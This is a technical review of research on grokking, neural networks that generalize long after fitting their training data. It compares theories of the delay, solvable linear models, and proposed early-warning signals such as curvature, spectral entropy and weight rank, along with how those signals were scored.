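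They also proved, under assumptions about the starting point, that training has two phases. The network first fits the data while its weights stay close to their initial values, and then the penalty dominates for a time proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). So the scaling from *Omnigrok* also holds for other penalties, but an observer has to know which kind of simplicity matters, and that depends on the rule the network will learn.

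In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) focus on the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights, instead of the weight norm. For optimizers such as Adam, which roughly standardize the size of each update, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the norm. Weight decay raises it by shrinking the norm, and might speed up grokking only because it makes each update larger relative to the weights.

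One experiment trained a transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117. Repeatedly resetting the weight norm to about its starting value made the network generalize quickly and consistently across random seeds. When the norm could change freely, the same result required strong weight decay. Another experiment kept the learning rate too low for grokking for up to several hundred thousand steps and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 triggered the jump, but 0.001 did not. A network can thus remain ready to generalize for a long time, and whoever controls the learning rate can choose when it does. This makes the jump hard to forecast before that choice is made.

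A high effective learning rate was not enough either. After the team added layer normalization to their transformer, networks with a fixed norm did not generalize. The normalization made the inputs to the attention heads too large, and the fixed norm prevented the heads from compensating. Networks generalized again once the team applied weight decay to the normalization's scaling weights. Lyle and colleagues conclude that to generalize, a network must substantially change its internal features, which theorists call moving from lazy to rich training, and must also be able to settle on a good solution.

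### How much the delay law reconciles

Truong and colleagues argue that both camps are partly right. The norm at the onset of grokking looks like a threshold because ordinary training with weight decay reaches about the same norm each time. Networks can also grok at other norms, which explains counterexamples like Golechha's. In their account, the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs, and the critics mostly studied settings where it does not, with layer normalization or penalties other than weight decay.

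The table also shows that the effective learning rate cannot be the whole explanation in this network, though it is not negligible. A network at ρ = 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times as high as one at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001, yet it took 11 times as long to grok. The paper's summary puts the learning rate's influence at about a factor of two, but at the usual norm an eightfold increase cut the wait by a factor of 3.2.

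The reconciliation is less complete for the other objections. The team did not rerun the experiments with images or with other penalties, so its account of those cases is an interpretation. It also does not explain why the wait grows exponentially or why the exponent doubles with attention. Signs of the generalizing circuit appeared in the embeddings while the norm was falling, but the team did not manipulate the circuit, so timing is the only evidence linking the two.

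### Using the norm as a warning

The weight norm takes almost no compute to measure, and it requires no test data or knowledge of what the network is learning. But predicting the jump from it requires a threshold, and Truong and colleagues had to train networks until they grokked to find the usual onset norm. That norm changed with the task and the training recipe. It was about 49 at a weight decay of 3 and 63 at 0.3. At a fixed weight decay, it rose from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97.

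Knowing the weight norm at which a network will grok does not guarantee an accurate prediction of when it will grok. The norm falls slowly near the onset, changing by less than 2% while test accuracy climbs from 80% to 95%, so a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the predicted step. The timing also depends on how quickly the norm approaches the threshold. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that networks with two different types of neuron grokked at identical norms, but the delay was 6.9 times as long for one type as for the other.

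The delay before grokking also varies with the random seed. Manir and Rupa trained five copies of a small network on addition modulo 97, with the same settings but different seeds. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked after 400,000. A formula that used only the learning rate and weight decay would have predicted the same delay for all five.

Nobody has measured a false-alarm rate for the norm. False alarms could be a problem, because networks trained on addition modulo 31 did not generalize within the budget even though their norm was below its usual onset value. A low norm can also mean that weight decay has prevented any learning, though the training accuracy would show this. When the norm is held fixed, as in the clamping experiments, there is no trend to extrapolate.

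Finally, networks that compute the same function can have different weight norms. In a network of ReLU neurons without biases, doubling every weight in one layer and halving every weight in the next leaves all the outputs unchanged. If the two layers have norms of 3 and 4, this raises the total norm from 5 to 6.3. A norm threshold from one training recipe therefore works only as long as training distributes the weights among the layers in a similar way.

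## Simple models in which the delay can be calculated

Forecasts from the weight norm rely on constants that researchers can measure only in networks that have already grokked. In a simple enough model, the data and the settings determine the whole course of training, so theorists can calculate the delay in advance. These models also show how much of grokking can happen without a neural network.

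### Two smooth losses and a late rise in accuracy

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies a model with no hidden layer. A "student" multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It learns from N examples with random inputs to copy a "teacher" of the same form with fixed weights. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs.

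New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the test loss is the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's. The training inputs are a finite sample, and by chance they vary more in some directions than in others. If ν is their variance along one direction, gradient descent shrinks the student's error in that direction at a rate proportional to ν. After t steps at learning rate η,

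training loss ≈ average of ν · e^(−4ηνt)

test loss ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt)

where the average runs over all directions. An error in a low-variance direction barely affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly, but it counts in full on new inputs. Random matrix theory gives the range of ν, which depends only on the ratio r = d/N. It runs from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)². With 900 weights for every 1,000 examples, that is from 0.0026 to 3.8.

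Both losses fall smoothly. To define accuracy, Levi and colleagues had to choose a tolerance, because a number that is only slightly off is neither right nor wrong. They counted an output as correct if its squared error was below the tolerance, which makes accuracy a function of the loss:

accuracy = erf(√(tolerance / (2 × loss)))

Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its center. Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss has fallen to a quarter of the tolerance. The delay is therefore the time between the training loss and the test loss crossing the same line. For r = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001, the formulas give these values:

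| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0086 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Test accuracy reaches 95% about 20,500 steps after training accuracy does, and nothing in the student changes abruptly at that point. The onset depends on the tolerance: at 0.1, the same run would reach 95% accuracy near step 130 in training and near step 2,100 on the test. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and not a change from memorization to understanding. Researchers have made a similar argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large language models.

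The tolerance explains the late jump in test accuracy, but not the whole delay. At step 2,400 the test loss is almost 90 times the training loss, whatever the tolerance. Even the jump is gradual here, since test accuracy takes more than half of the delay to climb from 47% to 95%. The argument is also weaker for modular addition, where accuracy depends only on whether the network ranks the right answer first, so no tolerance has to be chosen.

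In one *Omnigrok* experiment, a small network learned to imitate another, and its outputs counted as accurate if they fell within a chosen tolerance. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that grokking appeared at some tolerances and not at others, while the training and test losses fell together throughout. This weakens the original result.

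Levi and colleagues' formulas are a genuine forecast. They require only the numbers of weights and examples, the learning rate and the tolerance, and they matched experiments without any fitted constants. They also predict failure. If there are more weights than examples, the training data carry no information about some directions, and without weight decay the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/r. As r approaches 1 from below, the delay grows without limit. For very small tolerances it is approximately

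delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

At the tolerance used in the table, this shortcut gives 56,000 steps, so it is a poor substitute for the full calculation.

### Delays in linear models without an arbitrary tolerance

Other linear models show the delay in the loss itself, so it does not come from converting the loss into an accuracy. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that this kind of grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has many more weights than examples, so the training data determine the weights in only some directions. Gradient descent fits those quickly. In the remaining directions, the weights keep their random starting values, which spoil predictions on new inputs until weight decay shrinks them.

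The delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as in *Omnigrok*, so it can be made arbitrarily long. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 by about step 1,500, while the test loss stays above 0.01 until about step 12,000.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found a delay in a linear classifier, whose accuracy can be measured without choosing an error tolerance. The classifier has to separate two clouds of points that differ in one direction and contain strong noise in d others. With fewer than 2d training examples, it can separate them using the noise alone, and it never generalizes perfectly. With slightly more than 2d, it fits the noise for a long time before it learns the real difference. The delay can be arbitrarily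 long as the number of examples approaches 2d from above, and the test loss rises before it falls.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found that test accuracy can lag even when the classes are clearly separated, because the few training points closest to the boundary pull the classifier's offset away from its best value, and the offset returns slowly.

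### Lazy and rich training

Each weight in a linear model has a fixed effect on the output. In a neural network, changing one weight also changes the effects of the others. If the weights move so little that these effects stay nearly constant, theorists call the training lazy. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by its random starting weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

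Here f is the output for input x, w₀ are the starting weights, w are the current ones, and the gradient ∇f gives the effect on the output of a small change in each weight. In rich training this gradient changes, and the network learns features that suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and learns useful features only later.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant, α, controls laziness. If α is 100, the underlying network has to change its output by only 0.01 to change the final output by 1, so it can fit the data while its weights barely move. Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the initial speed of learning the same for every α.

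Their main experiment is a polynomial regression. The network receives D random numbers and has to learn

y = ½(β · x)²,

which depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction, β. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron applies the function h + (ε/2)h² to its weighted sum h. When ε is small, the starting features are nearly linear and poorly suited to a curved target. A lazy network would need about D²/(2ε) examples, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. Between these two numbers, the network can generalize only by learning features.

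Kumar and colleagues trained the network by plain gradient descent without weight decay. With 50 examples, it never generalized. With 500, training and test loss fell together. With 120, the training loss fell early, while the test loss rose at first and fell only later. They split the test loss into parts and traced its early rise to the network fitting the curved target with a linear function. In one run, the weights began to align with β after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test loss then fell.

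The weight norm rose during these runs, as it did in Golechha's experiment on handwritten digits. The team also found late generalization on addition modulo 23, with a rising norm and no weight decay.

A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. Another experiment replaced the target with patterns ranked by how easily the starting network could learn them. The network generalized immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

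Before training, researchers can calculate how well the starting features match the task, but the calculation uses the test labels. Kumar and colleagues also give no formula for the time or the number of examples needed. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet rigorously proved that a change from lazy to rich training produces grokking.

The evidence from transformers is weaker. Kumar and colleagues eliminated the delay in Nanda and colleagues' network by lowering α. But Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) show in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that dividing the learning rate by α² keeps steps comparable across values of α only for squared error and plain gradient descent. Transformers trained on modular addition usually use a different loss and optimizer. In their transformer, a larger α slowed grokking with the α² correction, whereas a smaller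 α slowed it at a constant learning rate. The effect of α may therefore come partly from step size.

Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer stopped behaving like a linear model early in training, long before it grokked. They call their mechanism sufficient but not necessary. Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that features changed continuously throughout training, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports the same.

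### One useful feature among many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, calculate how several causes of delay combine. Each input has one useful feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) times a signal strength s, and d useless features, which are random noise. The network's output is

f = θ · label + (useless features) · w, with θ = s·u·v

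where u, v and the list w are trainable weights. Test accuracy depends only on θ divided by the norm of w.

With 400 examples and 360 useless features, chance correlations let the useless weights fit nearly all the training labels quickly. Little error remains to push up θ, which grows at a rate proportional to its own size and so follows an S-shaped curve. Its time scale is

ℓ = 1/(2sρ), with ρ = (n − d)/n

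where n is the number of examples. The time until test accuracy reaches a target is approximately ℓ × H, where

H = 1/(1 − b) · ln[(1 − θ₀ − b)δ / (θ₀(1 − b − δ))], with b = λ/(sρ).

Here θ₀ is the starting value of θ, λ is the weight decay, and δ is the value θ must reach for the target accuracy. In this example, δ is 0.83 for a target of 95%. One unit of time is two training steps at a learning rate of 0.5. The formula gives the following waits.

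| Setting | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 400 examples, s = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.1, no weight decay | 1,900 |
| Same, but θ₀ = 0.01 | 3,100 |
| Same as the top row, but s = 0.02 | 950 |
| Same as the top row, but 800 examples | 240 |
| Same as the top row, but λ = 0.0001 | 2,500 |
| Same as the top row, but λ = 0.001 | never |

Doubling the number of examples helps far more than doubling the signal, because it raises ρ from 0.1 to 0.55 and also lowers the value θ must reach. Weight decay lengthens the delay here, and too much of it prevents the model from generalizing, because it also keeps the useful weights small. In modular addition, weight decay usually shortens the delay.

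When the number of useless features is close to the number of examples, θ can nearly reach its final value while test accuracy is still poor, because the useless weights are large. This adds a delay of about ½ℓ·ln(1/ρ). With more useless features than examples, the useless weights can fit the labels completely, and the network does not generalize.

In experiments with 400 examples, the observed times agreed with the predictions. But the formula requires the signal strength and the starting value of θ, and someone training a network on real data couldn't know either without already knowing which feature matters.

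### What the models leave out

Grokking on modular addition is striking because the network learns a trigonometric algorithm that nobody gave it, and nothing comparable happens in these models. A linear student has no features to discover. Gning and Dohmatob base their model on sparse parity but supply the useful feature from the start, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the search for the hidden bits. The network in the polynomial experiment has to find a direction, but that is much simpler than learning to multiply two inputs and combine several frequencies, as the modular addition network does.

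The linear models cannot fully explain modular addition. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Mohamadi and colleagues found that lazy networks can need many more examples on this task than networks that learn features. Levi and colleagues' explanation also doesn't fit the division run of Power and colleagues, because the test loss rose for tens of thousands of steps in that run but falls throughout in Levi and colleagues' model.

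Simple models are useful because they show that a delay is, on its own, poor evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm. Ridge regression can have an arbitrarily long delay in its loss, and a linear classifier can have a rising test loss followed by late generalization, yet neither discovers an algorithm. This is a good reason to solve simple cases first, as *Position* (2025) recommends for layered linear networks. However, these models do not show how much of the delay on modular arithmetic has a similarly ordinary cause.

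*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) gave networks part of the solution to small algorithmic tasks at the start. Before training, it calculated the subspace (the set of directions) in which the solution lies. When the networks started in that subspace, with nothing else changed, the median onset of generalization fell from step 64,050 to step 150. Networks that started closer to the subspace had shorter delays. On those tasks, the search for the right features accounted for nearly all of the delay.

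## Warning signals that need no knowledge of the mechanism

Calculating a delay in the simple models requires knowing which feature matters and how strong its signal is. Several groups have looked for quantities that anyone could compute during training without that knowledge. Some borrow the idea, from the study of ecosystems and other complex systems, that a system behaves differently when it is close to a sudden change.

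### Critical slowing-down

A system in balance returns to that balance after a small disturbance. Close to a tipping point the pull back weakens, so the system recovers more slowly and random disturbances pile up. Scientists call this critical slowing-down, and it is why ecologists expect rising variance and autocorrelation before a collapse. The simplest model is

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from balance and a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. A disturbance takes ln 2 / ln(1/a) steps to halve, and the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². At a = 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step and x varies 1.3 times as much as the noise. At a = 0.9 the figures are 6.6 steps and 5.3 times, and at a = 0.99 they are 69 steps and 50 times. An observer who records only x can see a approaching 1.

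A network that has memorized its training data looks a little like a system near a tipping point, since it sits near a balance between fitting the data and weight decay. But many grokking experiments compute every gradient on the whole training set, so little noise accumulates. Nanda and colleagues also found that their network moved steadily towards the general solution during the plateau, whereas a tipping point needs a state that stays balanced until it loses stability. The direct test would be to disturb a network and time its recovery, but the studies below measured fluctuations, curvature or internal structure instead.

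### The first few hundred steps

The loss curve can reflect the shape of the loss landscape. Suppose the loss has positive curvature λ along some direction. A gradient step with learning rate η then multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 1.9, the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot and swing from side to side. If ηλ exceeds 2, the swings grow.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measured such swings in the training loss over the first 400 steps by filtering out the slow trend and taking the variance of what remained. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of the pairs, at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When mapped over these settings, the variance and the test accuracy at step 10,000 looked alike. In one run, the network fitted the training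 data before step 300 and generalized near step 7,000, so a signal at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalization.

However, the team made the comparison only by eye, with no threshold, and left open whether larger swings should mean more generalization or less. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the swings and the outcome, so someone who knew those two settings might have predicted the outcome just as well without the loss curve. A better test would fix all the training settings and vary only the random seed.

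Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a signal in the way neurons work together. Several neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if they carry information together that none of them carries alone. The team used a measure called O-information, which for n variables is

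Ω = (n − 2) · H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)]

where H is entropy, the average information in bits. Three copies of one random bit give 1 + 0 = 1, and a positive value means redundancy. If two bits are random and the third records whether they differ, Ω is 2 − 3 = −1, and a negative value means synergy. Any two of those three bits look unrelated, so a measure that compares neurons in pairs would miss the connection.

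In one study, researchers trained a fully connected network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, grouped the neurons into ten clusters with similar activity, and searched all combinations of clusters for the strongest synergy. Settings that led to grokking showed a small peak in synergy early in training. The paper doesn't report how many steps before grokking the peak appears, and it gives no threshold for treating the peak as a warning. According to the paper, further experiments and statistical tests are needed before anyone relies on this signal.

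### Curvature

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposed a signal with an explicit alarm rule. The signal, called the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, the program takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and separately a step on B and then one on A. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths.

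For example, a single weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(x − 1)² and batch B has the loss 1.5(x + 1)². A step on A moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.23. In the other order, the weight moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The end points differ by 0.06. The steps on A and B from the starting point have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2. If both losses were linear, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

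The alarm triggers when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training, and it needs no test data. Xu, who had earlier studied modular arithmetic, tested it on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of parentheses and reports the nesting depth at each point. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came before the onset in 11 of those 12, by 800 to 112,000 steps. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the alarm came before the onset in all 15, by 200 to 65,000 steps.

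Much of that lead time depends on how the onset is defined. In the main analysis, the onset is the step at which test accuracy first reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row. A second analysis, of six of the same settings and seeds, uses the step at which test accuracy first crosses 95%.

| Task and seed | Alarm | Onset, 98% sustained | Onset, 95% first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
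| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 2,900 | 600 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 4,400 | 1,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 2,500 |

The alarm still comes first in every row, but on Dyck the longest lead falls from 7,300 steps to 1,200.

The alarm also gives little indication of when a run will generalize. The three Dyck runs in the table triggered it at the same step but generalized thousands of steps apart. At a learning rate ten times lower, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) was the last to generalize, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm (step 13,500) was the first, at step 29,000.

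Xu fits a power law to the lead times. For SCAN it is

lead time = 0.149 × (onset step)^1.18, with R² = 0.99.

He concludes that the lead time grows proportionally faster than the time to onset, because the exponent exceeds 1. But an alarm that always sounded at the same step would also produce this pattern, since its lead time would be the onset step minus a constant. The close fit is also unsurprising, because the onset step appears on both sides of the equation. For the slowest run, with its onset at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

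His interventions suggest that the measured geometry plays some part in the jump. On Dyck, a single push along the direction of the order effect brought the onset forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. Removing the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of learning delayed it to about 4,500. On modular arithmetic, the pushes had no effect, and the removal prevented grokking. But removing part of every gradient restricts learning in many ways, so the delays are weak evidence about curvature in particular. On SCAN, added noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in that experiment's unmodified runs, though unmodified runs at the same learning rate in the main sweep needed only 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

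### Spectral entropy

A network's activity can spread over many directions or concentrate in a few. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured this in the last hidden layer of a one-layer transformer, where each input produces a list of 128 numbers. They ran 512 training examples through the network, found the directions in which the lists varied, and computed

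H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 128

where pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k. H is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. An even spread over m directions gives ln m / ln 128, so 0.78 corresponds to 44 directions and 0.609 to 19. In ten runs of addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs, H fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at the onset. The onset here is 99% test accuracy, which the networks reached at step 14,360 on average.

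The paper gives two very different lead times. An alarm that sounds when H drops by more than 0.05 within a short window came 1,020 steps before the onset on average, about 7% of the wait. The larger figure, 12,370 steps, comes from a forecasting formula:

steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The team fitted the formula to nine runs, applied it to the tenth, and noted when the forecast first came within 20% of the true onset. Nobody could use this as a warning during a run, because checking the forecast's accuracy requires knowing the onset. The 20% criterion is also easy to meet. With H at 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average wait in these runs, so an early forecast does little more than predict the average.

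The reported forecast error of 3% to 4% is no more informative, because the team measured it one step before the onset, when predicting an immediate onset would have been almost perfect. The R² of 0.54, calculated over all measurements before the onset, is a fairer summary, as is the team's estimate that a forecast for a single run can be off by 6,000 steps in either direction. H did much better than the weight norm, which had an R² of 0.07, but the comparison did not include the step count as a predictor, even though the time left falls by one with every step.

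The value 0.609 would also be a poor alarm threshold. It is the average of H at the onset, so some runs generalized while H was still above it. In a repeat with five seeds, this happened in three runs.

The team describes the exponent of 1.65 as consistent with critical slowing-down. But in the formula, H falls faster as it nears the threshold. When half of the gap has closed, only about 32% of the time is left. Critical slowing-down concerns recovery from disturbances, which the formula does not describe.

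### The local learning coefficient

Curvature doesn't fully capture how many ways the weights can change without affecting the loss. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, the local learning coefficient λ measures this. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. For two weights with loss x² + y², the region is a disk with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, λ is ½, and if the loss is x⁴, λ is ¼. Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the three regions by factors of 100, 10 and 3.2.

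A low λ means that many settings do equally well, and in that sense the solution is simple. With n examples, the theory ranks solutions by n × loss + λ ln n, where lower is better. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower λ ranks higher.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with three million weights and a smaller transformer trained on regression problems. To do this, they sampled weights near the current ones and measured how much the loss rose. They divided each run into five stages at points where the λ curve was flat. In the language model, most stages matched a recognizable change. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned common phrases, and then formed the circuit for continuing a sequence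 that has appeared earlier in the text.

This method found changes that no one had specified in advance, which neither restricted loss nor the Fourier gap can do. But the team located the stages by smoothing the whole curve after training, and the changes took place during the stages, so the method dates changes rather than forecasting them. The team found no significant change in the last stage of each model.

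*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies the coefficient to grokking. It derives formulas for λ in small networks that learn modular addition, and treats grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Estimates of λ from the training data tracked the onset of generalization. The theory describes which solution is preferable, but the paper leaves the timing of the move to the dynamics of training. Like the critical dataset size, λ is therefore better suited to predicting whether a network will generalize than when.

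### Rank falls with the jump

Spectral entropy measures a network's activity. A similar calculation on its weights gives the effective rank, the number of directions that a weight matrix uses significantly. Many researchers have noticed that the effective rank falls when a network groks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that weight decay pushes the matrices towards low rank, and that this eventually makes the network generalize. If that were right, a falling rank might be a useful warning.

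Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested the idea on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. All 29 networks that grokked had memorized their training pairs by step 250, but their onsets (when test accuracy reached 95%) ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The fall in rank followed the onset rather than memorization. In the layer they studied most closely, the rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the network generalized early or late. The pair trained fifteen of these networks only after fixing the measure, and those gave nearly the same lag.

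The fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, but someone with test data would have noticed the improvement earlier. By the time the fall began, test accuracy had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks, compared with about 1% for chance. Three thousand steps before the onset, it already averaged 16%.

The same check casts doubt on the 1,020 steps of warning from spectral entropy, which the team counted back from 99% accuracy. In a similar network, test accuracy is already well into its rise 1,020 steps before it reaches 99%. A leading signal has to change before test accuracy rises above chance, and its timing has to track the start of that rise from run to run. The fall in rank tracks the start of the rise but doesn't come before it. The timing of the curvature alarm on Dyck doesn't track the start of the rise.

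Low rank could still be part of the cause of grokking even if it appears late, so Mehendale and Chopra also imposed it from the start by writing a weight matrix as the product of two narrower ones. The trained network needs about 13 directions in the layer that feeds its neurons. Limiting the rank there to 32 did not change the average onset of grokking, at about step 14,000. Lower limits delayed it, and within the 25,000 steps allowed, four of five networks grokked with a limit of 24 and three of five with a limit of 16. Similar limits on the embedding table, which needs 8 directions, stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking in that time.

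The right control for a rank limit is a network with the matrix split in two at full rank, because the split alone changes when grokking begins. In a fully connected network without attention, this split moved the onset from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 then delayed it to about step 4,100. The rank limit therefore more than doubled the wait, although a comparison with the ordinary network would suggest that it made grokking start three times sooner.

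The experiment rules out low rank as a shortcut, but it does not settle whether compression at the time of the jump helps complete it. A network may need many directions while it is learning the rule and few afterwards. With five runs per limit, small effects would also be hard to detect.

### Runs that never generalized

The studies differ greatly in how they treated runs that never generalized.

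| Signal | Runs without generalization | Behavior of the signal in them |
|---|---|---|
| Early oscillations | part of the grid, judged at step 10,000 | no alarm rule to apply |
| Synergy | very strong weight decay, unsuitable starting weights | low, or dropped quickly |
| Curvature | six without weight decay | alarms not reported |
| Spectral entropy | one fully connected network | fell far below the threshold |
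| Effective rank | seven transformers | fell by 15% to 23%, compared with 60% |
| Periodic structure | the same seven, and five networks trained on random answers | rose early in all twelve |

The controls may have been too easy a test of synergy. Clauw and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.03, at which a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step and a weight decay of 50 reverses the sign of every weight. Such networks may have been unable to learn even the training data, and training accuracy would then have been enough to identify them without calculating synergy.

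Xu reports no false positives, meaning only that none of his six control runs grokked. He does not say whether any of them triggered the alarm. In his earlier controls on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even though the runs did not grok. That growth meets one of the alarm rule's two conditions, a tenfold increase.

Spectral entropy gave a clear false alarm in its only control. A fully connected network learning addition modulo 41 memorized its training pairs within 500 steps, and H fell to 0.15, but test accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps. The authors attribute the failure to the lack of attention. The lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation, because fully connected networks grokked modular addition in experiments by Clauw and colleagues and by Mehendale and Chopra.

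The last row of the table comes from a metric that Mehendale and Chopra tested alongside rank. It measures how closely each neuron's weights, or the embedding table in a transformer, resemble a single wave, much like the Gini coefficient of Nanda and colleagues. It rose before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in every failed run.

Six of the seven transformers that failed to generalize may only have been slow, in which case their alarms were correct. They had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1. If the wait is inversely proportional to weight decay, as in *Omnigrok*, an onset near step 10,000 would move to about step 100,000 or 33,000, but the runs stopped at step 25,000. The five networks trained on random answers are a stricter control because they had no rule to find, and the measure rose in all five.

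Other studies had runs that did not grok but left them out of the analysis. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether the time to grok depends exponentially on a change in free energy, the quantity that singular learning theory uses to rank solutions. Its analysis covers only the 168 runs that grokked, 33.6% of the total. The roughly 332 runs that did not grok would have been enough to measure a false-alarm rate to within a few percentage points.

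## Forecasts made in advance and scored: grokking runs and induction heads

Most studies of general warning signals included few or no runs that never generalized, but Howe trained some on purpose. He fixed his most important forecasting rules before the test runs existed and published the rules that failed along with those that passed. Most of his grokking forecasters failed at least one test. He had more success with a small circuit in language models, whose formation he could forecast in individual runs.

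### Scoring a forecast

Lead times are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time. Howe therefore compared the forecasters' lead times while allowing each one false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never jump. Suppose a loose threshold gives 12,000 steps of warning but raises false alarms in 9 of 100 such runs, while a strict one gives 8,000 steps and 4 false alarms. The forecaster's score is 8,000, because only the strict threshold meets the limit. Howe chose the thresholds and the best forecaster on one set of runs and measured their performance on another.

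The failing runs serve as negative controls. Runs that are only slow make poor controls, so for the language models he made failure certain by removing either the training-data patterns that reward the ability or a layer the ability needs.

Before each blind test, he committed the rule and the pass mark to a public code repository with time stamps. He also wrote down in advance which results would mean a line of work had failed, and four of those results occurred.

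### Grokking runs

The grokking experiments reuse 466 runs from earlier work. Some runs train transformers on modular arithmetic, and others train fully connected networks on handwritten digits in the style of *Omnigrok*. In some of them, Howe had shifted the onset of grokking by up to a factor of about 100, using methods that included holding the weight norm fixed and adding a contrastive prior. This prior is an extra training term that rewards the network for giving similar representations to inputs that have the same answer.

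His companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), shows that such interventions can speed up grokking on modular addition. When the extra term encoded only that a + b and b + a belong together, all 15 networks grokked, typically 2.7 times as fast as runs with the same seeds but without the term. When the weight norm was also constrained, five networks grokked 17 times as fast.

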